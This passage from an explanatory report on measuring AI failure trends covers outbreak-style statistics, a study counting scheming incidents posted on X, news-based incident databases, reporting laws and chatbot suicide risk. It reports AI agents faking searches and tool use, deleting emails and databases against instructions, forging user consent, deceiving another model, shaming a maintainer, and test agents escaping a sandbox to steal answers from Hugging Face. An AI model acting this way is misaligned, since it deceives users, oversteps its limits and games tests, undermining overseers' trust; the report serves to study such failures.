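The actual number of false alarms depends on how the counts vary. A Poisson count with a mean of 20 exceeds 28 3.4% of the time, which gives about 90 a year. But if the cases come in bursts and the variance is twice the mean, the count exceeds 28 nearly 10% of the time, which gives about 250 a year.

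Rare failures can cause many of the false alarms because there are so many kinds. *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* examined 2,304 diseases. The algorithms it compared never raised an alarm for 1,345 of them, which never had five cases within four weeks. Among the other 959, the diseases with the lowest counts had very low false-alarm rates, but there were so many of them that together they produced more false alarms than any other group.

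One remedy is to wait for several high counts in a row, as *A Bayesian spatio‐temporal approach for real‐time detection of disease outbreaks* illustrates. If the weeks are independent, requiring two in a row cuts the false alarms from 130 a year to about six. But the rise from 20 to 25 fake searches would then take about 22 weeks, instead of four, to trigger an alarm.

Another remedy is to control the *false-discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, from 1995. Each cluster gets a p-value, the chance of a count at least as high as this week's if nothing has changed. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank i with

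i × q/m

where q is the share of false alarms the analyst will accept. The procedure finds the last p-value that is within its limit and raises an alarm for that cluster and all those ranked before it. Here are the seven smallest p-values in an invented week with 50 clusters and q = 10%.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | yes |
| 2 | 0.0008 | 0.004 | yes |
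| 3 | 0.0030 | 0.006 | yes |
| 4 | 0.0075 | 0.008 | yes |
| 5 | 0.0120 | 0.010 | no |
| 6 | 0.0300 | 0.012 | no |
| 7 | 0.0400 | 0.014 | no |

The ordinary 5% rule would raise seven alarms. The *Bonferroni correction*, which limits the chance of any false alarm in the week to 5%, would raise two, because it counts only p-values up to 0.05/50 = 0.001. Benjamini–Hochberg raises four. If nothing changed all year, Benjamini–Hochberg would raise false alarms in about five of the 52 weeks, assuming the clusters vary independently.

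None of these corrections helps if the expected counts are wrong. *A statistical algorithm for outbreak detection in multisite settings* simulated sick leave at 50 companies over 52 weeks, with a target false-alarm rate of 2.5%. A new model with random effects for differences between companies came close to that rate, while the flexible Farrington algorithm was further off.

The analyst must also avoid testing a cluster on the same data that made it look interesting. Among thousands of clusters, some will be unusually large in March by chance, and testing them on the March data will make their size look meaningful. Testing them on a fresh sample from April avoids this problem.

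### Searching old logs before calling a failure new

A newly named failure always seems to begin on the day someone names it, because until then nobody counted it and people almost never reported it. The analyst therefore has to look for it in older conversations before concluding that a new version introduced it.

An AI judge may have read the old logs at the time and still missed a failure. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 judge an agent that was looking up the answer to a coding task in the project's history. The judge labelled this a "routine investigation step" and identified the problem only after it was given a report of the trick. Old logs with no flags may therefore contain many cases of the failure.

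A fair search applies one case definition and one grader to random samples from each version, ideally without telling the grader which version wrote each sample. The definition should cover older forms of the failure. If it is based on examples from the newest version, the grader may miss the same failure worded differently in an older one. The old samples must also be large enough for a rare failure to appear.

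Sometimes the old logs no longer exist. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues had to use rated conversations, which Anthropic keeps longer, to look back to late 2024. They graded more than 500,000 of them and found a rise in potentially distorting conversations, with a sharp increase around June 2025, shortly after Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out.

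The researchers didn't conclude that the new models were responsible. The rate rose over several months instead of jumping at the release. A shift towards riskier topics couldn't fully explain the increase, because the rate also rose within those topics. But the people who rated conversations may have changed. For instance, if better models made fewer basic errors for users to complain about, a larger share of the remaining ratings would come from personal conversations.

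A developer that has deleted its old logs but kept the old model can run recent conversations through that model. If the old model also fakes searches, the failure isn't new to the latest version, although the replay can't show how often users encountered it at the time.

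## Reports of deceptive AI agents on X

A developer can search its old logs or rerun an old model, but outsiders mostly rely on what users choose to publish. For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs searched X for screenshots of AI systems deceiving or disobeying their users. They found 4.9 times as many incidents in the last month of their data as in the first. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the London think tank where they work, has continued the count as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

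### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The search covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A post had to mention AI, contain a word that suggested misbehaviour or alarm, and include an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model then removed clearly unrelated posts, with instructions to keep borderline ones. Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, read the remaining posts and their screenshots and scored each from 0 to 9.

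| Stage | Number left | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 | |
| Passed the first screen | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Scored 5 or more | 895 | 0.49% |
| Unique incidents | 698 | 78% |

The study's case definition is broader than its title suggests. *Scheming* means that an AI system covertly pursues goals that its user or developer doesn't share. The study counts "scheming-related" incidents, which require only the covertness or the conflicting goal. An agent therefore qualifies if it openly deletes files against instructions, or if it pretends to have run a command, which is similar to faking a search.

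The grader had to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors and give 0 to any post without a transcript. A post that only complains that the 9:40 train doesn't exist would score 0, while a screenshot in which the assistant admits that it never searched might reach 5. Such admissions, which appear in several of the study's examples, are weak evidence, because a model accused by a user may also admit to something it didn't do.

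A score of 5 means that the screenshot or transcript is clear and scheming-related behaviour is a better explanation than an ordinary error, but with some reservation, such as partial evidence or minor behaviour. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. The incident that scored 8 involved an agent running on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model act on a user's computer and accounts. After a volunteer rejected the agent's code for matplotlib, a popular programming library, the agent published a blog post shaming him.

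The score depends partly on the quality of the evidence, so better screenshots can raise the count even if AI systems behave as before. Raising the threshold from 5 to 6 would cut the number of incidents from 698 to 182, a factor of 3.8. If the count falls by a similar factor between thresholds of 4 and 5, screenshots clear enough to add one point to every post's score would raise the count about fourfold.

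### The check against two human raters

To test the grader, two experts scored 52 posts. The researchers averaged the two scores, and the experts discussed any post on which they differed by more than two points. Nine language models then scored the same posts three times each. The researchers measured agreement with *quadratic weighted kappa*:

κ = 1 − (Σ wO)/(Σ wE)

The sums run over all possible pairs of scores. O is the share of posts that received a given pair, E is the share expected by chance, and w is the squared difference between the two scores. A disagreement of four points therefore counts 16 times as much as a disagreement of one. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

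Agreement between the two experts was 0.70. Of the nine models, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed most closely with the experts' consensus, at 0.77. This doesn't show that it grades better than a person, because an average of two raters is less noisy than either rater alone. The researchers also chose the best model using the same 52 posts, which slightly inflates its result.

The larger problem is that the 52 posts don't resemble the data. The researchers picked them to include examples of each behaviour as well as irrelevant posts, but only 895 of the 183,420 screened posts (1 in 205) scored 5 or more. Even a grader that raised no false alarms on 52 harmless posts could have a false-alarm rate of 5%. A rate of 0.1% would produce about 180 false alarms among the screened posts, a fifth of the 895. Reviewing a random sample of the 895 by hand would show roughly how many are genuine.

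A constant rate of false alarms can't explain the growth. If 0.1% of screened posts were false alarms, they would account for about 31 of the 65 incidents in the first month and 53 of the 319 in the last. The remaining incidents would have grown 7.8-fold, more than the published figure. False alarms could exaggerate the trend only if they became more frequent per post.

### Removing duplicates

One event can produce many posts. An OpenClaw agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails while ignoring repeated commands to stop, and 112 posts in the collection described it. If each had counted separately, the last month's total would have been 430 instead of 319, and the rise would have been 6.6-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues removed duplicates in three stages:

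1. They compared AI-written summaries of the posts, giving more weight to rare words, and grouped those with an average similarity of at least 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. This turned 895 posts into 809 clusters.
2. They merged clusters that shared a product and a type of action, such as Claude and deleting data, if all the posts fell within 60 days and had an average similarity of at least 0.15. This left 690.
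3. They reviewed every group of three or more posts and corrected the mistakes, which brought the total to 698. The study calls this review manual, but its list of software names Claude Opus 4.6 for the task.

The review counted six posts about Claude deleting data as separate incidents, and they described six different users' losses between December and March. It also counted five posts about Replit, a coding service, as five incidents, which looks wrong. The study's notes describe one of the five as a later report of a database deletion already on the list, another as a follow-up to a wiped codebase, and a third as a round-up of several agents' failures. The deletion seems to be one the press covered in July 2025, before the study period.

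Mistakes of this size can't create a 4.9-fold rise. Some would even hide growth, because as incidents become more frequent, more unrelated ones share a product and an action within 60 days, and the second stage may merge them.

Removing duplicates also does not correct for the effect of publicity. If the story of the deleted emails prompted ten other users to post their own agents' failures, the count would rise by ten, because each post would describe a separate, genuine incident.

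### Growth compared with discussion

The study compares two windows of 32 days each.

| | 12 Oct–12 Nov 2025 | 9 Feb–12 Mar 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| Screened posts | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Negative posts about AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |
| Incidents per 100,000 screened posts | 209 | 597 | 2.9-fold |
| Incidents per 100,000 negative posts | 43 | 166 | 3.9-fold |

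Dividing by the volume of discussion removes the effect of anything that multiplies all such posts equally, such as more people using X. Incidents still grew 2.9-fold relative to screened posts. The standard error of the logarithm of this ratio is √(1/65 + 1/319) = 0.136, so the 95% interval is 2.2 to 3.7 if incidents are independent. In the study's regression, the daily counts had 1.8 times the variance that independent events would produce, which widens the interval to 2.0 to 4.1. By the log-odds method, the incidents' share of screened posts doubled about every 11 weeks.

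Shaffer Shane and colleagues used a Mann–Whitney test to compare every day in the first window with every day in the last. The later day had more incidents in about 99% of the 1,024 pairs, which would almost never happen by chance (p = 5.2 × 10⁻¹²). They also ran a regression on all 152 days, which gave growth of about 47% a month, or about 27% after adjusting for the number of screened posts and negative posts. The adjusted trend stayed significant in a model that allows for more scatter, but the p-value rose from less than one in a billion to 0.006.

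These tests show that documented incidents rose faster than the discussion around them. They can't identify the cause because they include no data on how many people used agents or what share of failures those people posted.

The amount of discussion about AI is also a poor measure of how much people use agents. Many people who complain about AI on X have never run an agent, so the number of complaints could stay level while agent use grew tenfold. A better denominator would be the number of posts with screenshots of agents at work, including those in which the agent did well. That number would rise with both agent use and the habit of posting screenshots, but it wouldn't correct for a new interest in failures specifically.

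### How far reporting would have to change

If failures per use stayed the same, the growth in agent use and the growth in the reporting probability must multiply to 4.9.

| Growth in agent use | Growth in reporting needed |
|---|---|
| None | 4.9-fold |
| 1.7-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 3-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 4.9-fold | None |

Reporting alone could therefore explain the trend if users posted 1 in 10,000 failures in October and about 5 in 10,000 by March. Reporting also changes when users post clear screenshots instead of vague complaints.

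Even a fivefold change in four months would involve few people. If incidents had only kept pace with screened posts, the last window would have contained about 111. It contained 208 or so more, which is six or seven a day worldwide. Unreported failures are far more common. At the rate that Williams and colleagues measured for "Lying About Tools" in GPT-5.4, ten million ordinary chat replies would contain about 20,000 cases. A few hundred newly motivated users could therefore have produced the whole excess without any change in the AI systems.

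### More agents, new models or more failures per use

More people were probably using agents. OpenClaw came out in November 2025, so its failures had little or no chance of appearing in the first window. By March it accounted for the most widely shared incident and the highest-scoring one. The study doesn't include the number of OpenClaw incidents, so outsiders can't recalculate the growth without them. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that software developers using AI at work posted most of the cases recorded in 2026.

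Growth in ChatGPT's weekly users is a poor proxy for growth in agent use, because agents may have spread much faster. Neither the study nor the Observatory's published updates include a measure of agent use. The type of use also matters, because an agent with access to a live database can do damage that the same model couldn't do in a chat window, and its user has more reason to post about it. An expert quoted by Common Dreams argued that exaggerated marketing would lead more people to use AI for riskier tasks.

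Shaffer Shane and colleagues list ten releases during the five months, including Claude Opus 4.5 in November, GPT-5.2-Codex in December and Claude Opus 4.6 in February. With so many releases, almost any rise in incidents would coincide with one. It would be more telling if incidents involving one company's products jumped after its release while those involving other companies' products didn't, but the study has no such breakdown.

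OpenAI's logs provide the closest evidence on failures per use, and it is mixed. "Lying About Tools" rose with GPT-5.4 in March, too late to affect most of the last window. "Misrepresenting Work Completion", which is closer to many of the deceptions on X, hardly changed. Calculator hacking fell in December, while incidents on X were rising. But these rates cover only ordinary chat, so the failure rate among agents may still have risen.

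The researchers write that the growth could reflect a greater tendency to scheme, wider or heavier use of agents, or changes in reporting, and they don't choose between these explanations. More agent use probably explains a good part of the growth, given the timing of OpenClaw, but exactly how much is unknown.

### Which model was responsible

The data don't support a comparison of versions, because the study publishes no counts by model. The grader had to list the AI models that each post mentions or shows, with "Unknown" as an option, but the list doesn't separate the model that failed from others in the same post. In one incident, Claude Code got Gemini to transcribe a video by falsely presenting the task as help for people with impaired hearing. The list for that incident should include both models, although only Claude Code deceived anyone.

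The study's main table of examples describes 26 incidents, but only two descriptions name a specific version (Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Thinking). Others mention a product such as Gemini or simply "an AI agent". The name OpenClaw doesn't identify the underlying model either, because OpenClaw is a framework. A label in a screenshot can also be wrong. In one incident, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot pretended to be Claude Opus for seven hours.

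Even perfect labels wouldn't be enough without figures for how much people used each model and how likely they were to post its failures.

### The July 2026 record

According to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), the Observatory reported on 28 August 2026 that incidents rose from 158 in June to 306 in July. *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, treats July as a record and lists the whole month's count as a single incident. But the study had already found 319 incidents in its last window.

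This is because the record refers to a different period. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the Centre as reporting 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with a previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. The Insider's *ИИ-модели все чаще выходят из-под контроля пользователей* gives 9 July as the start of that 30-day period.

| Period | Incidents | Days | Incidents per day |
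|---|---|---|---|
| 12 October–12 November 2025 | 65 | 32 | 2.0 |
| 9 February–12 March 2026 | 319 | 32 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 30 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 31 | 9.9 |
| 9 July–7 August 2026 | 338 | 30 | 11.3 |

The summer peak is a record, but it is statistically indistinguishable from the peak in March. At March's rate of 10.5 incidents a day, 30 days would have produced 315, which is 23 fewer than the summer peak. The difference between two such counts has a standard deviation of about 26 from chance alone, and more if incidents cluster.

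None of these accounts mentions a change in the search terms, grader or threshold, but none confirms that the method stayed the same. The March peak of 10.5 is close to the study's average of 10.0 for the window ending on 12 March, so the Observatory doesn't seem to have rescored the spring data by a very different standard. If it has since switched to a stronger grader, July's count could be higher for that reason alone.

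The daily rate of reports fell by about half between March and June. Growing agent use and a steadily rising failure rate would have pushed it up, so something else must have pushed it down. Perhaps the novelty of posting about agents wore off, or developers fixed some of the failures.

July's rebound coincided with heavy publicity about AI systems escaping control, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Some users may have posted failures that they would have ignored in June. Based on the overlapping totals, the first seven days of August had 32 more incidents than the first eight days of July. Publicity could explain this increase, but so could a real rise in failures. Daily counts could show whether the increase started before the news broke.

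Arab 48's *تزايد حوادث فقدان السيطرة على أنظمة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports, without giving figures, that the Observatory also found a growing share of incidents in its more serious categories. Changes in how readily people post incidents distort a share less than a total, because the share stays the same if people become equally more likely to post minor and serious ones. But news about dangerous agents might well encourage reports of serious incidents most.

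### The case for watching public posts

Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that public posts are valuable mainly as an early warning. Posts can appear within minutes of an incident, while the EU's AI Act gives companies 2 to 15 days to report a serious one. Outsiders can collect them without a company's permission or legal powers of investigation, and can cover every developer's models at once. The posts also describe behaviour in real use, rather than in an artificial test that the model might recognise.

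News-based databases miss most of these cases because incidents such as a deleted folder rarely get news coverage. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counts 148 new entries in the AI Incident Database from May through July, fewer than half of the Observatory's total for July alone.

The researchers compare minor incidents to near misses in aviation, which can expose a weakness before it causes a crash. They accept that posts can't show how often a behaviour occurs, and they want base rates from developers' internal data.

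This argument is stronger than the one based on the 4.9-fold rise, because an early warning can be useful even if the count is biased. At June's rate of about 37 incidents a week, a doubling would stand out within a week. Someone could then read the new posts to see whether they describe a new failure or more examples of an old one. But the study doesn't report how quickly the pipeline flagged incidents, so its speed in practice is unknown.

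Reading these posts can reveal failure modes such as forged consent. In one incident from the study, Claude wrote itself a message approving the deployment of a website, acted on it, and then claimed that the user had sent it. The August update describes agents inserting fake user messages into conversations and imitating a user's writing style to authorise the deletion of a source-code folder. The posts can't show whether forged consent became more common between the two reports, but they describe it precisely enough for a developer to write a case definition and search its logs for each version.

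Shaffer Shane has called on companies to publish the incidents they find themselves, including minor ones and near misses, Arab 48 reports.

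## News-based incident databases

The two best-known public collections of AI incidents, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, consist mainly of failures reported in the news. Few of the failures that users post on X become news. Both collections show a steep rise in recorded incidents, but this does not prove that AI is becoming more dangerous.

### How press reports become incidents

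The AI Incident Database relies on contributors who submit links, mostly to news articles, and on human editors who decide which ones describe a distinct incident. In mid-2026, Mengesha and colleagues found that the database held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit stories they happen to read, though some use keyword alerts or searches. If a few of the most active contributors lost interest, the number of new incidents added could fall noticeably.

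The OECD's monitor collects news stories automatically. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A language model then sorts the events into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news. By mid-2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

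The two methods make different mistakes. The monitor processes news in a rolling four-day window, so it may treat articles about the same event as separate events if they appear further apart. For example, if a newspaper reports in March that a traveller missed a job interview because an assistant invented a train, and covers the traveller's lawsuit in May, the monitor may count two incidents. The monitor also picks up general articles about a type of harm. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 entries for 2025 about chatbots and self-harm, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles. In the AI Incident Database, by contrast, editors sometimes file a series of related events as one incident.

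### Why counts of the same database differ

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. Another count of the same database gives 346 for 2025. Both can be right, because editors keep adding incidents to past years. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) includes the same caveat.

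Late additions affect the growth rate as well as the totals. If an analyst counts the 2024 and 2025 incidents on the same day in early 2026, the 2024 total includes an extra year of late additions, so the comparison understates the growth.

An analyst can date an incident by the month it happened or the month someone reported it, and this choice can reverse a trend. For 75 incidents involving self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues found a rising trend by incident date and a falling one by report date.

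There is no full-year figure for 2026 yet. The database grew from 1,200 incidents in October 2025 to 1,460 by mid-2026, roughly 30 a month, which is about the 2025 rate. Atherton counted 148 entries from May through July, or about 49 a month. Both rates measure additions to the database, which may include older incidents.

The OECD's monitor recorded a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026, when its six-month average was 326. But the OECD used a different method before November 2024, so some of the rise from earlier counts may come from the change in method.

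### Where incidents drop out

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass to enter a database. A fake search for a train could get lost at any of them:

| Stage | How the incident gets lost |
|---|---|
| Detection | The invented train happens to exist, so the traveller never finds out. |
| Attribution to AI | The traveller misses the interview but assumes the railway cancelled the train. |
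| Recording | The traveller used a temporary chat and kept no copy. |
| Disclosure | The company pays compensation, and the traveller agrees not to talk about it. |
| Capture | A local newspaper covers the story, but no contributor sees it. |
| Scope | The traveller catches another train, and the database requires actual harm. |

The losses multiply across filters. If half of the incidents that reach each of six filters pass it, 1 in 64 reaches the database. If the share passing each filter then rises from 50% to 60%, the count about triples even if the number of incidents stays the same. Small changes at several stages, such as more people recognising AI errors and more contributors using automatic searches, can therefore look like a large rise in harm.

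The filters also distort comparisons between failure modes. Sudden, dramatic harm to an English-speaking victim has a good chance of being recorded. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. In their example, the harm goes unrecorded because no victim can afford to sue and no journalist notices, and the lender eventually replaces the model.

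Companies could fill many of these gaps, but disclosing failures can be expensive for them. McGregor (2026), the founder of the AI Incident Database, explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that a company that records how its AI harmed someone may have to give the record to the victim's lawyers. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. Many companies collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without the legal label of "harm".

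### Incidents as a share of AI news

In a presentation on its monitor, the OECD reported that incidents had risen while their share of all AI-related news events stayed stable. This share helps separate a rise in incidents from general growth in AI coverage. For example, if AI news doubles from 10,000 events to 20,000 and incidents double from 500 to 1,000, the share stays at 5%.

The ratio can't show whether AI fails more often, because it compares incidents with news events, not with uses. If use of AI quadrupled in the same period, recorded incidents per use would have halved. If use grew by only 50%, they would have risen by a third. These figures assume that journalists cover the same fraction of incidents as before. The ratio could also be stable because newsrooms like a steady mix of stories, since an editor who wants one AI scandal for every 20 AI stories can probably find enough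 in any year.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) applies the same idea to types of incident. It sorts incidents into 14 themes, such as cyberattacks and child safety, and finds that some themes make up a growing share of the coverage, some come and go, and some decline. As with virus variants, a theme's share can fall while its number of incidents rises.

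### Why few entries name a version

News stories usually name a product, such as ChatGPT, and the victim may not know which model was running. The harm may also have built up over months in which the developer released several versions. The date of the incident narrows down the possible versions, but not to a single one if users could choose between models or the company was in the middle of a rollout.

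In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit reportedly deleted a live database after the user repeatedly told it not to change anything. The name "Replit" identifies the service but not the model behind it.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) tried to collect better records for AI agents. It found that the general databases don't consistently require details such as which tools the agent had, how independently it acted and whether a safeguard failed. The registry requires these fields, with "unknown" as an option. It has 487 records, merged from 602 candidate reports. Its system details include the vendor and the agent's capabilities, but not the model version.

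A version field alone wouldn't make versions comparable, because a few sources can dominate a collection. In the registry's main analysis, 75 of 336 records came from a single website, and none of them involved actual harm. Excluding that site raises the share of records with actual harm from 24% to 31%. Similarly, if a security researcher spent a month attacking one version of a model, that version would look worse than versions nobody had examined.

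### Correcting for delay, exposure and attention

Abraham and colleagues try to turn press counts into a measure of risk by correcting first for reporting delay, then for exposure, and then for media attention.

Recent months look quiet because some of their incidents haven't reached the database yet. If editors normally record 40% of incidents within a month, and they have recorded 30 from the past month, the estimated total is 30/0.40 = 75. Here is the same calculation for three invented months, as seen from the end of September:

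| Month | Recorded so far | Share normally recorded by now | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 68 | 90% | 76 |
| July | 52 | 70% | 74 |
| August | 30 | 40% | 75 |

The raw counts fall by more than half, but the estimates are flat. The August estimate is the least certain. From chance alone, the true total could be about 57 to 99, and if the share recorded were 30% instead of 40%, the estimate would be 100.

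Delays vary greatly by type of incident. They averaged 170 days for self-driving cars, while half of the deepfake incidents since 2021 appeared within about a day. Abraham and colleagues therefore corrected only the last four months of the deepfake data, and they never multiplied a count by more than five. The correction may still be too small, because the delays were measured only for incidents that have already surfaced. An incident from 2025 that surfaces in 2028 isn't in the data, so typical delays look shorter than they are.

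The second step divides by exposure. Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues used the popularity of eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a code-sharing site, as a stand-in. They added up the programs' stars, which users give as a kind of bookmark, and let each star lose half its weight every 24 months.

Stars measure interest among GitHub users, and many people who make deepfakes may never visit the site. The researchers also rescaled the index to run from 10 to 100, which limits growth in measured exposure to tenfold no matter how many stars the programs gained. If stars grew 100-fold and incidents 50-fold, incidents per star would halve, but incidents per point of the index would grow at least fivefold.

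The third step adjusts for attention, which the researchers measured by Google searches for "deepfake". They fitted this equation:

log μ = a + b₁t + b₂t² + b₃M + log E

Here μ is the expected number of incidents in month t, M is search interest in standard deviations, and E is the exposure index. The estimate for b₃ was 0.633, so a rise of one standard deviation in searches is associated with e^0.633 = 1.88 times as many incidents. The 95% interval for this ratio is 0.85 to 4.2, which includes 1, so attention may have no effect.

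More searching may lead to more reporting, but incidents also lead people to search. Deepfakes of Taylor Swift, for example, drew worldwide attention to the subject when they spread in January 2024. Adjusting for searches therefore removes some of the real rise in deepfakes along with the extra reporting.

### Six phases, and the deepfake case

Abraham and colleagues use the corrected series to place each type of incident in one of six phases, much as health agencies describe the stages of an epidemic:

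| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, though some may have happened. |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents are sporadic, with no sustained growth. |
| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use. |
| Endemic and unmitigated | The rate per use has settled at a high level. |
| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue, but controls have lowered their rate and severity. |
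| Rare and mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and mild, and controls work. |

The deepfake data cover 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Raw counts stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. In the corrected series, an algorithm that detects sudden shifts found the decisive one in March 2022. The researchers used a simplified set of three phases, classing the 60 months before that month as dormant and the 43 months from then on as endemic and unmitigated.

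A shift from a low to a high level appeared under every setting tested, but its date and the current phase varied with the settings. Some settings moved the shift to February 2022 or September 2021. A finer division of the data put the start of the clearly elevated period in January 2023. It also classified the last eight months as close to the historical average, even though they had 13.2 incidents a month, the highest rate in the data. Depending on the rules, deepfakes in those eight months were endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, or rare and mitigated.

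"Endemic" is also a misleading word for what the series shows. Each point compares the actual count with the count the equation predicts, and the prediction already includes an accelerating trend (the terms b₁t and b₂t²). A level line after March 2022 therefore means that incidents kept pace with a rising prediction, not that their rate had settled.

Forecasts were no more stable. Three standard models predicted averages of 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 deepfake incidents a month for the following year.

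Abraham and colleagues conclude that their method and all similar ones are inadequate for judging risk without human experts. Part of their evidence is a test on self-driving cars, in which press data agreed with official crash reports hardly better than chance. They want expert panels to declare the phase, using the models as one input. Experts can consider facts that the counts leave out. For example, a regulator can order a company to take its cars off the road but can't recall deepfake software that thousands of people have copied.

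The paper doesn't test such a panel, and its examples of expert judgement come from the researchers themselves. Mengesha and colleagues, using a different method, left the trend in deepfake scams unclassified because attackers don't report their attempts and failed attacks leave no trace. Leaving the trend unclassified is probably better for now, given how easily the phase changes with the settings.

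A premature label can spread quickly. In early 2026, a post on the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline described such fraud as industrial in scale and cited the post as a study.

### What reporting laws will add

A legal duty to report could bypass several of the filters, because companies would have to report incidents whether or not a journalist found them. Existing laws cover few of the incidents these databases are meant to count.

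The EU's AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, and developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to report them to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has to combine or publish these reports, and that the definition of "serious" leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. An amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

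California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, apply only to a handful of frontier developers. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), both laws define a "critical safety incident" in the same words. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

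The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 fell outside all four, according to California officials. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model in an environment without internet access. Agents running on these models exploited an unknown software flaw to get online, then attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part, Mission Local reports. At a state hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

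Arnold and Llerena had explained in July why such an incident might not have to be reported. The attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so only the deception category could apply. The models may have deceived OpenAI, and the test wasn't designed to make them do so. But the incident also had to demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and that was hard to argue. Arnold and Llerena object that officials often can't judge such conditions until they have the details a report would contain.

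The incident became public because both companies chose to disclose it. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own tests. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI identified the models on 21 July. Without OpenAI's announcement, a database entry would not have named the developer or the model version.

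Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A database will show a cluster of such incidents in late July, at least partly because one disclosure prompted others.

Even when an incident meets the threshold, the public may learn little about it. *SB 53* exempts the reports from California's public records law, and New York's law doesn't require publication. The California Legislature required the Office of Emergency Services to send a report to lawmakers and the governor, which could at least provide a total. But Arnold and Llerena note that companies have to supply little more than a date and a short summary. An outsider could hardly calculate a particular version's failure rate from that.

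Thresholds this high will also make the totals too small to show a trend. If California received three reports one year and six the next, the 95% interval for the change would run from a halving to an eightfold rise. A fake search would add to the total only if it led to serious harm.

Several proposals would widen reporting. Arnold and Llerena want companies to report unexpected or alarming behaviour, including in unreleased models, before it causes harm. McGregor suggests that governments start with security incidents, because they already have systems for sharing data on software flaws. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls for mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents and a voluntary, anonymous database modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation.

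These changes would reveal more failures, but they wouldn't necessarily show how common each one is. Kumar and colleagues point out that NASA says its own aviation reports can't be used to estimate how often events happen or whether they are increasing. To track failures across versions, it would help more if each report included the model version and the developer published how much people had used that version.

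## Chatbots and users at risk of suicide

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, a figure that incident reports can't provide. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people a week.

The AI Incident Database covers this whole disclosure in one entry, *Incident 1253*, but a single death also gets one entry. For example, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* counts the suicide of a 14-year-old as one incident. The 14-year-old had talked for months with a persona on Character.AI, a service that offers fictional chat partners. Anyone who adds up such entries has to decide what counts as one case.

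### A question with four fixed parts

Mengesha and colleagues make that decision before counting, using a template of subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe. They ask in how many conversations per calendar year a US user seeks support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them.

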